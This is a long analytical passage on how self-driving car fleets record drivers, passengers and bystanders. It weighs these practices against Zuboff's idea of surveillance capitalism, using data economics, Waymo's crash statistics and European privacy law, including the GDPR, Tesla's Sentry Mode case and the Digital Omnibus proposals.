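Riders also pay fares, so Waymo has to please them to stay in business. Zuboff argues that a paid product can still be mainly a means of extracting data, and gives the Nest thermostat as an example. A taxi ride fits this description poorly, since the fare pays for the journey. On the present evidence, Waymo takes part in surveillance capitalism as an advertiser but does not depend on it. That would change if it sold predictions based on riders' destinations or cabin video.

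### Training on bystanders' footage

When a Tesla owner agrees to share clips, the arrangement is close to Zuboff's reinvestment cycle. Tesla uses the clips to improve its driving software, then sends the improved software to the owner's car. The owner also paid for the car, as iPod customers paid for their iPods.

In Google's early years, the people who supplied the data also used the search engine. A self-driving car that films a street uses data about other people to improve a service for its owner or passengers. A pedestrian in the footage has bought nothing and will not receive the software update.

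A company can reply that pedestrians benefit too, because the footage teaches cars not to hit them. If the trained car replaces a worse human driver, this is a real gain, and may matter more to a pedestrian than a better search result. But Zuboff valued the early Google for its balance of power with users as well as its usefulness. Google needed its users about as much as they needed Google, and they could have gone elsewhere. Pedestrians have no similar power over Waymo, because they have no business to withdraw and may be able to avoid the cars only by avoiding the street.

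The software is also trained to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Zuboff's definition of a prediction product, read literally, covers this. But the prediction is useful for only a few seconds, stays in the car and helps the car give way to her. Nobody buys it to profit from her behaviour. The company earns money from rides or software, and would earn the same without knowing her name.

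Uber's survey cars are harder to classify. Uber no longer develops a self-driving system, so it supplies the footage to others. But its partners receive street scenes, not predictions about the people in them, and their contracts forbid them to profile anyone.

Some critics use a broader standard. Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2021) condemns Google for making web users identify stop signs and traffic lights, which gave it free training data. If collecting free training data were enough to count as surveillance capitalism, footage of bystanders would qualify, but so would much ordinary machine learning. The term would no longer distinguish companies that improve their products from those that sell forecasts of their customers' behaviour.

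Training on footage of bystanders is not surveillance capitalism under Zuboff's definition, because there is no market for predictions about them. It is not the benign cycle she describes either, and her objection to companies taking data without asking still applies. She argues that such companies take over the right to decide about privacy more than they destroy privacy itself, and a pedestrian has no say in whether a clip of her becomes training data.

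### Who decides what training requires?

Footage counts as surplus only if it exceeds what companies need to improve their systems, and the companies estimate that need themselves. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London, argued in 2018 that the companies present a choice as a necessity.

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, summarise Stilgoe's argument. Machine learning has moved from clever algorithms that need little data to simple ones that need a lot. Once a company adopts the second approach, it has a reason to collect as much data as it can, whether or not a particular recording makes anyone safer. If the company calls this a technical requirement, the public has less chance to debate it. Stilgoe also thinks that society should be learning about self-driving cars while the cars learn to drive, but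 that companies have kept much of this learning to themselves. Perry and Ammari suggest that manufacturers could use simulation, anonymised data or volunteers instead of compulsory monitoring.

Researchers interviewed 16 Americans who regularly drove cars with driver-assistance software, 12 of them in Teslas. Ten considered data sharing necessary for improving the technology. Participants often defended cabin cameras by saying that a car has to see the road, but that explains only the outside cameras. Drivers had to accept the cabin camera to use the test version of Tesla's self-driving software. One driver, a privacy researcher, was most concerned about passers-by, who may not realise that a parked Tesla is filming them.

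Sixteen volunteers cannot represent drivers in general, and their answers do not prove that companies persuaded them. Some may have decided on their own that better software was worth sharing their data. The interviews do show how easily people can use a good reason for one camera to excuse another.

Engineers can reply that they tried methods that need less data. Nobody could write enough rules by hand to cover cases such as the puddle in Elluswamy's example, engineers can't make rare events happen on request, and simulators also learn from real video. On this view, developers chose methods that need a lot of data because they produce better driving.

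This argument is a convincing defence of learning from recorded driving, but a much weaker one of how much companies collect and on what terms. In some experiments, training on about a third of a dataset worked as well as training on all of it, and a network can learn to steer without video of the driver's face. Stilgoe's criticism therefore holds for how much footage a company keeps and whom it asks for permission, but less well for the decision to train on footage at all.

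### Keeping footage indefinitely

In 2009 the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, said that search engines do retain such information for some time. Zuboff replies that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines, meaning that Schmidt described a business decision as if it were a feature of the technology.

The same reasoning applies to cars up to a point. If a company stores data after the car has used it, someone decided to keep it. But that decision does not prove that the company wants to sell predictions. Engineers can use a clip of a near-collision to test new software for years, which is reinvestment.

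Most of the uneventful street footage that companies keep without a deletion date is more than training requires, so it meets Zuboff's definition of surplus. But no company is known to use it to make predictions about bystanders, or to have buyers for such predictions, so keeping it is not yet surveillance capitalism.

Continuous recording by self-driving cars creates the conditions for surveillance capitalism. Google used its search records only to improve its own services until investors wanted revenue, and GM kept OnStar data long after it had served its purpose, then found buyers. Street video would be harder to make money from, since someone would first have to identify the people in it and link their appearances. Cabin video is a greater risk because Waymo already knows who booked the trip. A short, fixed deletion period would reduce both risks without requiring anyone to trust the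 company's future plans.

### Ordinary capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, doubts that Zuboff has found a new kind of capitalism. The subtitle of his 2019 review for *The Baffler*, which Climateer Investing reposted in part, is a complaint that she emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. In passages quoted by efeefe, he agrees that advertising-funded companies have reasons to extract ever more data, but objects that she explains only the value that comes from behavioural surplus, not how the digital economy produces the rest. Without that wider account, he argues, nobody can judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives.

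Carmakers' practices strongly support this objection. GM sold cars and subscriptions to its customers and also sold their driving records, all to make money. Tesla saves the cost of survey drivers when its owners collect footage, much as companies have always looked for cheaper materials. A review in The New Atlantis explains Zuboff's contrast between surveillance capitalism and a car sale, in which the buyer gets the car and the seller gets the money, and then questions whether surveillance capitalism is really new.

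The boundary of surveillance capitalism also shifts. Zuboff used Apple's iPod to illustrate a fair exchange, but *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) lists Apple among the surveillance capitalist giants. Companies do change, but a theory that can reclassify its own counterexample as a surveillance capitalist gives little help in deciding whether Waymo is one.

Morozov's criticism weakens Zuboff's claim about a new economic order more than it weakens her distinction between uses of data. GM's driving records were a by-product, like a sawmill's sawdust, but unlike sawdust they could be used to charge the customer more. The distinction between using data to improve the service and giving it to someone who will use it against the customer is still useful, whether or not the second practice is new.

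### Monopoly or prediction?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, shares Zuboff's alarm but disagrees about the cause. In a summary of his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, published by Boing Boing (2020), he argues that the danger is large technology companies using monopoly power to control people's lives, not AI that can brainwash people.

Some of Zuboff's evidence for companies' power over behaviour comes from people who build the systems and so have a reason to exaggerate. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain, for example, told her that the technology could make people do things, even if it worked on only 5% of them.

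GM's scores were crude, but they still cost people money. Doctorow's explanation fits this better than one based on powerful predictions, because an inaccurate score can do as much harm as an accurate one if insurers rely on it. A driver who switches insurers may find that the new company buys its reports from the same supplier.

If monopoly is the problem, competition could help passengers. A rider who dislikes cabin cameras could choose a company that deletes the video after each trip. A pedestrian would gain much less, because companies do not compete for her business. If five competing companies each ran as many robotaxis on her street as Waymo does now, they would film her five times as often.

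## Who gains from the recordings, and who bears the cost?

Five competing companies may film the same pedestrian, who has no contract with any of them. The companies, their customers and the public all benefit from the recordings, and so does the pedestrian if cars trained on them hit fewer people. But some of these groups agreed to the exchange, some had little choice, and some never knew about it.

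### Companies

Companies gain from fares, software sales and savings on survey driving. Jones and Tonetti (2020) use self-driving cars in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* to explain why the industry as a whole could gain more. Most goods are *rival*, meaning that using them up leaves less for others, as when someone eats a kilogram of rice. Data is nonrival, so Tesla, Uber and Waymo could all train on the same clip of a mattress falling off a lorry without using it up.

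In the simplest version of the model, a company's output depends on its labour, L, and its data, D:

output = D^η × L

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × data from one company's trips

The exponent η sets how much data matters. N is the number of companies, x is the share of its own data that a company uses, x̃ is the share of other companies' data that it can use, and α is the weight on its own data. Suppose α is one half and five equal companies each generate 100 units of data. Each trains on 0.5 × 100 = 50 units if they share nothing, and on 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 × 100 = 300 if they share everything. Sharing therefore gives every company six times as much data with no extra driving. This raises output per worker by about 11% at the economists' illustrative value for η, 0.06, and by about 6% and 24% at the other values they try, 0.03 and 0.12.

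Companies still hoard data, because selling it helps rivals replace them. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, a company that sells all its data has a 20% chance of being replaced each year, which gives it an expected life of five years. Each company therefore uses its own data with too little regard for its customers' privacy, and sells too little to others.

Waymo and Tesla keep their street footage to themselves. Uber supplies footage to several developers, which is closer to the sharing that some economists consider ideal. Sharing could reduce filming, because a company with access to another's clips of a junction has less reason to send its own survey cars there, but it would also leave more companies holding each clip.

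Jones and Tonetti propose that customers should own the data and sell it to any company that wants it. In most of their numerical examples, people are better off under this rule than when companies own the data. However, the model includes only customers' data and customers' privacy. A Tesla owner with the right to sell her car's recordings could sell a clip of a stranger's front door to ten companies. The model also leaves out companies that use data to charge some people more, so it cannot be used to assess a case like GM's.

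### Drivers

Drivers who share clips get better software in return. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 people, for 45 to 90 minutes each, to learn how drivers see this exchange. They recruited them through social media and Volunteer Science, a website for research volunteers. Each had used a car with driver-assistance software at least three times a week for six months. The researchers analysed the interviews with *grounded theory*, which means they labelled passages of the transcripts and built themes from the labels, without testing a fixed hypothesis.

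Only three of the drivers voiced privacy concerns specific to their cars. The drivers gave three main justifications for the data collection, and many gave more than one.

Fourteen drivers trusted the manufacturer. One had read Tesla's privacy agreement and noticed nothing in it about sharing data with third parties. Drivers tended to accept that a company collected data but were uneasy about it sharing the data with others. They had no way to check whether it did, and GM's customers in California had read a notice in which GM denied selling their data while it was doing so.

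Ten thought the technology needed the data, and thirteen compared the car with phones and websites they already used. One said his information had been "out there somewhere" since he began shopping online in 1995. Another was not worried, although he thought Tesla knew more about him than Google did because he could stop sharing his location on his phone but not in his car.

Perry and Ammari interpret these answers as *digital resignation*, a term the communication scholars Draper and Turow use when people want control over their information but believe they cannot have it. On this view, companies encourage resignation with long policies and settings that have little effect, so a driver who accepts the terms has not necessarily approved of them. Perry and Ammari acknowledge that this may not fit every driver, and one driver said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far".

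Drivers also knew little about what they were accepting. Only one managed to get her car's records from Tesla. The records listed when the doors had opened and her speed second by second. The detail surprised her even though she was a privacy researcher.

Sixteen interviews can reveal drivers' reasons but can't reliably show how common those reasons are. If one driver in five held a particular view, a random sample of 16 would include at least one such driver 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But this sample was not random. The drivers had volunteered, used the technology regularly and mostly owned Teslas, so people who avoid these cars because of the cameras were unlikely to take part. We therefore can't estimate the share of all drivers who trust the manufacturer from the 14 of 16 who did. Interviews may also understate concern, because people tend to name more specific worries when a researcher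 describes a concrete use of their data.

### Are drivers unpaid testers?

Perry and Ammari argue that drivers who used the test version of Full Self-Driving were working as unpaid testers for Tesla. To get the software, drivers often had to earn a high Safety Score, which measured habits such as hard braking and aggressive turning. They then supervised the software and corrected its mistakes, and Tesla could use the corrections for training. One interviewee, a police officer, carefully logged his takeovers because he saw them as marks against his record as a tester.

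Survey companies pay drivers to collect similar material. Tesla owners drive about 13.7 billion miles a year with the software in about 1.3 million vehicles, or roughly 10,500 miles and 420 hours per vehicle. At the invented survey-car price of $50 an hour used earlier, replacing one owner's driving would cost $21,000 a year. But if Musk's 2024 estimate of one useful mile in 10,000 still held, each owner would supply only about one useful mile a year. Tesla needs the whole fleet but could easily do without any one driver, so no driver can bargain for payment.

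A driver could reply that she was going to work anyway, wanted the software and gets the improved version. She can also refuse to share training clips. Perry and Ammari describe the cars as uploading video continuously, but Tesla's notice describes occasional clips of up to 30 seconds.

This reply is convincing about the footage but less so about the supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising partly automated cars is so monotonous that it wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. An owner who tests unfinished software has to supervise it, takes on some of the risk, and puts other road users at risk who never joined the test. "Unpaid tester" is a fair name for that owner, but a poor one for an owner who only agrees to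 share clips.

Drivers also had less choice about the cabin camera than about sharing training clips. An owner can decline to share clips and keep the car's other features, but a driver who disliked the compulsory camera could avoid it only by giving up the test software.

### Passengers

Passengers get a ride, which is worth more than the fare to some of them. When Waymo opened its Nashville service to everyone in June 2026, it quoted James Brown, president of the National Federation of the Blind of Tennessee. He said that every ride in his life had depended on someone else until he could use Waymo.

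In return, the company has video of the whole trip. Most people can refuse by travelling some other way. Neuman cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, 71% said they would feel uncomfortable doing so, and 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. The question was about riding in general, so the discomfort may have little to do with cameras.

Brown can refuse the camera only by giving up the independence that makes the service valuable to him, so his consent is less free than that of someone with a car at home. A friend who shares a ride may never have opened the app or seen its privacy policy. Consent would mean more if passengers could accept the cabin camera for safety during the trip but refuse to let Waymo store the video or train on it.

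### Bystanders

Economists call harm that a deal causes to people outside it an *externality*. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show in *Too Much Data* that deals over data are especially prone to externalities, because information about one person often reveals something about others.

In a simple economic model, an online platform has two users and values information about each of them at 1. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she sells her data. The two users are so alike that her data reveals almost everything about the second user, who may value his privacy far more. He then has little privacy left to protect, so he will sell his own data for almost nothing. Because his data also reveals almost everything about her, her price falls towards zero too. The platform gets both users' data almost free, at prices that do not reflect how much either of them cares about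 privacy.

In general, the lowest price a person will accept covers only the *extra* information that her own decision gives away:

lowest price = value of privacy × (share known if she sells − share known if she refuses)

Suppose a resident owns a camera-equipped car and would lose $30 worth of privacy a year if a company could reconstruct his whole daily routine. If nobody else shares footage, he will want $30 for his clips. But if his neighbours' cars film him leaving home every morning and already reveal 90% of the routine, his clips add only the remaining 10%, and his price falls to $3. He accepts the $3 and loses $30 worth of privacy in total, $27 of it because of his neighbours' footage. For the same reason, a driver can reasonably say that Google already knows everything, and her saying so doesn't show that she never cared about privacy.

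A pedestrian without a car is worse off, because nobody offers her any price. Suppose that a year of clips from one car is worth $10 to a company, and that the owner minds sharing them by $2. Any payment between those two figures makes both of them better off. Twenty people regularly walk along the owner's street, and each would pay $1 to stay out of the clips. Everyone's gains and losses add up to:

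10 − 2 − (20 × 1) = −$12

The deal goes ahead because the company and the owner have no reason to count the $20. It would be worthwhile overall only if each pedestrian's loss were less than 40 cents. Now suppose the company blurs the clips, which costs $1, makes them worth $1 less for training, and cuts each pedestrian's loss to 10 cents:

10 − 1 − 1 − 2 − (20 × 0.10) = +$4

The result depends on the numbers, which so far leave out safety. If the clips also prevented $15 worth of injuries to the public, the unblurred deal would come out $3 ahead, and the blurred deal $19 ahead if blurring did not reduce that benefit. A large safety gain can therefore justify recording people, but not necessarily every way of doing it.

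Acemoglu and colleagues' model fits driving software imperfectly, because the platform in it earns money by predicting what individual people are like, which training a car doesn't require. A pedestrian's loss is mostly the risk that someone later identifies her, so it may be small for a clip the company soon deletes and larger for one it keeps for years. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that everyone can refuse to sell their data, since pedestrians can't refuse to be filmed.

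The economists find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax on each data transaction, set separately for every person, would solve it in theory but is impractical. They propose instead that an intermediary process each person's data before a company receives it, removing whatever the data reveals about other people. This would protect everyone except the person who shares the data, whom anonymisation usually protects. Blurring strangers in an owner's clips before upload is a rough equivalent.

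This also narrows the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, who worry that companies share too little data with each other. Companies may be duplicating footage they could pool while also collecting too much about the people filmed. They could share clips of rare events more widely once they removed the identifying details that training doesn't need.

Consent in the usual sense is hardly possible on a street, because pedestrians would have to give it before the car came into view. Perry and Ammari suggest that recording cars could display a sign to people nearby. Pedestrians would then know they were being recorded, but they could refuse only by taking another street.

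Surveys are little help in judging what bystanders would accept. Pew asked about riding in driverless cars, and Perry and Ammari interviewed only drivers. Residents of Palo Alto, Houston and Nashville have complained about Waymo's cars, but complaints don't show how common a view is, and some of these were about traffic or parking.

### The wider public

The public's main gain is fewer crashes, and the evidence for Waymo is strong. In June 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same 220 million miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles on its safety data page and reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies that its cars were in about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers (55 divided by the unrounded reduction, 0.948).

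| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance could easily have made a count as small as three higher or lower. The usual 95% range extends up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

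To make the comparison, Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It takes human crash counts from police records for the same areas and divides them by the miles people drive there. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

Both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first figure would make them look twice as bad as they are.

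An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

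*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo itself, used the same approach over 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than for human drivers at junctions and 92% lower for crashes involving pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

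In an independent check by IIHS, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read company reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and excluded about a quarter, such as those on private land. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

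Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would have reported. IIHS puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

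Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries, since a robotaxi between trips has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the injuries in crashes of driverless cars from several companies with those in human drivers' crashes. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points:

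1 − 21.8 / 37.5 ≈ 42%

Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Jang's figures describe what happens once a crash has occurred, not how often cars crash, so this is not 42% of Waymo's safety gain. Waymo points out that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The comparison is also limited because the human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would compare better with Waymo than the average driver does. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no deaths occurred.

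Robotaxis may also add traffic, for example by driving empty between trips. But at an injury crash rate 82% lower than human drivers', Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased (1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6).

These figures measure the whole system, including sensors that work in the dark and software that keeps to the speed limit and can't drive drunk. Recordings clearly contributed, because the software was trained on them. But the crash figures can't show how many of the 55 avoided crashes, if any, depended on keeping ordinary street footage for years. They are good evidence for letting the cars record, but not for letting companies keep the footage as long as they do.

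Waymo's safety record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other operators published few or no mileage figures and federal rules did not require them to. In a city where only those other companies operate, the cars may film residents every day and leave them no way to check whether the streets have become safer.

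## What does the law allow?

Privacy law can help people whom the cars film without asking, but how much depends on where they live. Europe and the UK regulate every use of footage that could identify someone. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection comes mostly from state laws, which customers can use more easily than passers-by can.

### When street footage is personal data

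The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both cover information about anyone who can be identified, even if the company never learns the person's name. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2023), a report for the UK's transport department, treats images of faces and number plates as personal data. Waymo and MOIA acknowledge in their notices that their footage can include faces and number plates.

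The GDPR can still apply to blurred footage. If a colleague could recognise a woman in a blurred clip by her red coat, she is probably still identifiable, which makes the clip personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) that the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data but does cover data that someone could link back to a person, for example through a vehicle identification number. So although Tesla does not connect driving data to an owner's identity by default, much of that data may still be personal.

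The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* requires a company to state its purposes when it collects personal data, and forbids it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Data minimisation* limits it to the data it needs for those purposes. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but it doesn't set a number of days. Chapman recommends that operators publicly justify keeping camera footage for more than 31 days.

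Vaguely stated purposes weaken these limits. MOIA and Wayve list the development of driving functions as a purpose, followed by "other services". Mobileye also uses their recordings for its own purposes. MOIA does not explain those purposes itself and refers to Wayve's website instead.

The EDPB's guidelines on connected cars support both sides of the argument about how much data carmakers should collect. The Board warns of a "very high risk of excessive data collection" as carmakers add sensors, but accepts that machine learning may need a lot of data over a long period. It advises companies to process data inside the car where possible, and to consider anonymising anything they send out. The guidelines are the most detailed European guidance on connected cars, but they offer much more to drivers than to pedestrians because the Board excluded the filming of public places, on which each member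 state has its own rules.

### The grounds that Waymo relies on

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Waymo lists its grounds for Europe in its privacy policy.

| What Waymo does | Ground it gives |
|---|---|
| Opens accounts and provides rides | Its contract with the rider |
| Uses vehicle recordings to map roads and to test and improve its cars | Legitimate interests |
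| Uses vehicle recordings to develop and promote new products | Consent where the law requires it, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Uses vehicle recordings to deal with fraud, disputes and illegal activity | Legitimate interests, or consent for sound |
| Answers enforceable government requests | Legal obligation |

Consent cannot cover the second row because, as Chapman points out, a company can't obtain it from other motorists or pedestrians. The company can rely on legitimate interests instead, provided it weighs its own interest against those of the people it films.

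The UK has removed that condition for *recognised legitimate interests*, a category created by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that includes preventing and investigating crime. A company must still show that using the data is necessary. Waymo relies on this ground for crime, but only in the UK. If its staff in London saw teenagers apparently firing a gun from a car, as staff did in San Mateo, they could tell the police without first weighing the teenagers' privacy, whereas in Germany Waymo would have to show that its interest outweighed theirs.

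The new legal ground does not cover training. A company in the EU also cannot build an archive just because the police might find it useful, since the EDPB does not accept answering police requests as a purpose in itself.

### Weighing training against privacy

Waymo says it has carried out balancing tests and offers more information about them on request. MOIA's notice gives more of its reasoning, so its case is easier to check. Suppose one of MOIA's survey cars records a 30-second clip in which a woman steps out from behind a van, and the company wants to train on it.

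**Does the company have a legitimate interest?** MOIA and Wayve say their interest is in developing automated driving to make roads safer. Chapman regards safety as a purpose that companies and the public share. The law accepts ordinary commercial interests too, so almost any developer would pass this part of the test.

**Does it need this data?** The company has to show that it could not do the job as well with something less intrusive. MOIA argues that software trained on pixelated people would fail to recognise real ones. The experiments described earlier support this for blurred bodies but not for blurred faces. MOIA's stronger argument is that the head helps to show what someone is about to do. But the measured benefit is small, and replacing the real face with a generated one can mostly preserve the head's direction.

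Necessity also limits how long the company can keep footage. It could justify keeping the clip of the woman and the van for years, but not one of an empty pavement, which is easy to replace. A carmaker could answer that, after a crash, it may have to show what footage it used to test its software long before. That would justify keeping the test set, but not the whole archive.

**Do her interests outweigh the company's?** The company can point to fewer injuries, and to the fact that it does not try to identify her. But she did not choose to take part and probably does not expect it. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, it counts against a company when people do not expect it to train models on their data. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests, and a street camera films children all day. The footage may also show someone entering a church or a clinic. MOIA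 calls such sensitive material random and promises not to analyse it. Chapman also sees a risk in labelling. Marking which pedestrians are children or wheelchair users helps a car drive safely, but the system should keep those labels apart from anything that identifies those people.

Safeguards can change the legal result. MOIA puts signs on its cars, and a pedestrian can tell the driver that she objects. The driver will note the objection and pass it on, but cannot erase anything.

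On the evidence about training needs, the test would probably come out differently for different uses of the same street video:

| Use | Need for the data | Main concern | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the car at that moment | Clear | Very little, if the car doesn't save the image | Passes |
| Testing new software on a near miss | Clear, since the clip is hard to replace | It may show someone at a frightening moment | Passes, with restricted access |
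| Training on ordinary scenes with blurred faces for a month | Good | Acquaintances may still recognise people | Probably passes |
| Keeping ordinary scenes with visible faces for 15 years | Weak | Repeated sightings and unforeseen uses | Probably fails |
| Giving the video to another company for its own purposes | Depends on those purposes | A recipient the pedestrian has never heard of | Needs a separate test |

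These are judgments, and a regulator might give the safety benefit more weight. But a company that applies one test to its whole archive would be using the strong case for some clips to justify the rest.

### Thirty seconds of blurred video

A bystander in Europe has the right to a copy of the data a company holds about her. She can ask the company to erase the data or object to its use. If she objects, the company must stop using it unless it has compelling reasons to continue. To use these rights against a company that runs a fleet of cars, she needs to know when one of them filmed her.

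The form that Waymo provides for people in the UK shows the difficulty. She can ask for access or erasure, but she has to give the place, date and time, and Waymo warns that precision is "critical". A passing car is near her for only about seven seconds. If Waymo centred the 30-second clip exactly on the time she gave, she would appear in it only if she was right to within about 18 seconds:

(30 + 7) / 2 = 18.5 seconds

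Staff can presumably look further than that, but she still needs to have noticed the car and checked the time. On a street as busy as the one in Palo Alto, a regular walker would pass about 80 cars a month. To ask about them all, she would need the details for each one, and she might receive 40 minutes of video.

Waymo has to protect the other people in the clip, but the form makes no exception to the blurring for the applicant's own face. If Waymo blurs her face too, she can't be sure that she is the person in the picture or see how clearly the original shows her.

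If a person recorded by Waymo's cars asked for everything the company holds about her, Waymo could answer only by searching its archive for her face, which would make the archive far more dangerous. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a company to identify people it cannot already identify from its data, and it limits several of a person's rights unless she supplies enough information to identify her.

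Bystanders therefore gain more from duties that companies must meet without being asked. A fixed deletion period would erase the walker's 80 sightings without any forms. In many cases, the EDPB expects companies that send personal data out of a car to assess the risks in advance. Chapman recommends an independent audit of these assessments every year. A bystander can also complain to a regulator, which can examine the whole system instead of one clip.

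### Tesla's parked cars in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority investigated Sentry Mode, the Tesla feature that films people near a parked car. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023), four outside cameras filmed continuously whenever the feature was on, and the car kept an hour of footage each time. Katja Mur, a board member of the authority, said that if every car did this, "no one could go anywhere in public without being watched", as quoted in The Star's *Dutch watchdog decides against fine after Tesla alters security cameras* (2023).

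Tesla changed its security camera software during the Dutch data protection authority's investigation. It switched the cameras off by default, made the headlights flash to warn passers-by when filming begins, and shortened the time the car keeps images. The authority then decided not to fine the company, and concluded that the owners, not Tesla, were legally responsible for what their cars filmed, according to IAPP's *Investigation by Netherlands DPA prompts changes to Tesla security cameras* (2023).

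The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that a householder's security camera was not exempt because it also filmed the street. Tesla's cameras film the street too, so an owner may have to comply with the GDPR without knowing it. In Germany, a consumer group sued Tesla for failing to explain this, and Tesla agreed to warn buyers, according to IAPP's *Tesla to warn of security camera risks in Germany* (2023).

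A robotaxi company could not pass this responsibility to a customer, because it runs the cars itself. If a Waymo parked outside a Dutch church and kept recording, as one did in Nashville, the authority could ask Waymo why a parked car needed to record, how long it kept the images, and how passers-by would know they were being recorded. The Dutch case changed what the cameras captured, while most privacy rules in practice affect only what happens to the recordings later.

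### What an owner can demand

The ePrivacy Directive also protects car owners in the EU. It usually requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on someone's phone or computer, and the EDPB considers a connected car the same kind of device. The main exception is for data strictly needed for a service the user asked for, such as navigation. Training future software is not such a service, which is consistent with Tesla asking owners before it collects fleet-learning clips.

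The EDPB wants this consent to be separate from the contract to buy the car, specific to each purpose, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company that collects data for maintenance can't pass it to an insurer without asking again, so in Europe GM could not legally have sold driving records without that further consent. The Board admits that consent works less well in borrowed, rented and second-hand cars, whose drivers may never have seen the request. It also expects personal data that is no longer needed to be deleted when a car is sold.

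The consent rule protects the device's owner. It does not give a pedestrian recorded by a Tesla the right to refuse, and in a robotaxi the device belongs to the company.

Under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, people who own or rent a connected product can obtain the data it generates and have it sent to another company. In its customer disclosure, Tesla offers data in machine-readable form, in near-real time where possible. It may demand confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, and it checks that requests do not infringe other users' rights.

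Tesla also forbids recipients to use the data to develop competing products or services. An owner could therefore send driving records to a repair shop but not sell clips to a rival developer of driving software, so the Act does not create the open data market that Jones and Tonetti had in mind. Even where the Act allows a transfer, the GDPR protects the strangers in the pictures.

### The EU's plans for AI training

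In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's data laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. One would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Member states opposed this clause in a draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, agreed a position that includes a version of it.

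Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. That basis includes a balancing test, which would still apply, and people could still object.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, reads the text very differently. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened "in the context of AI", and that the promised safeguards are duties companies already have.

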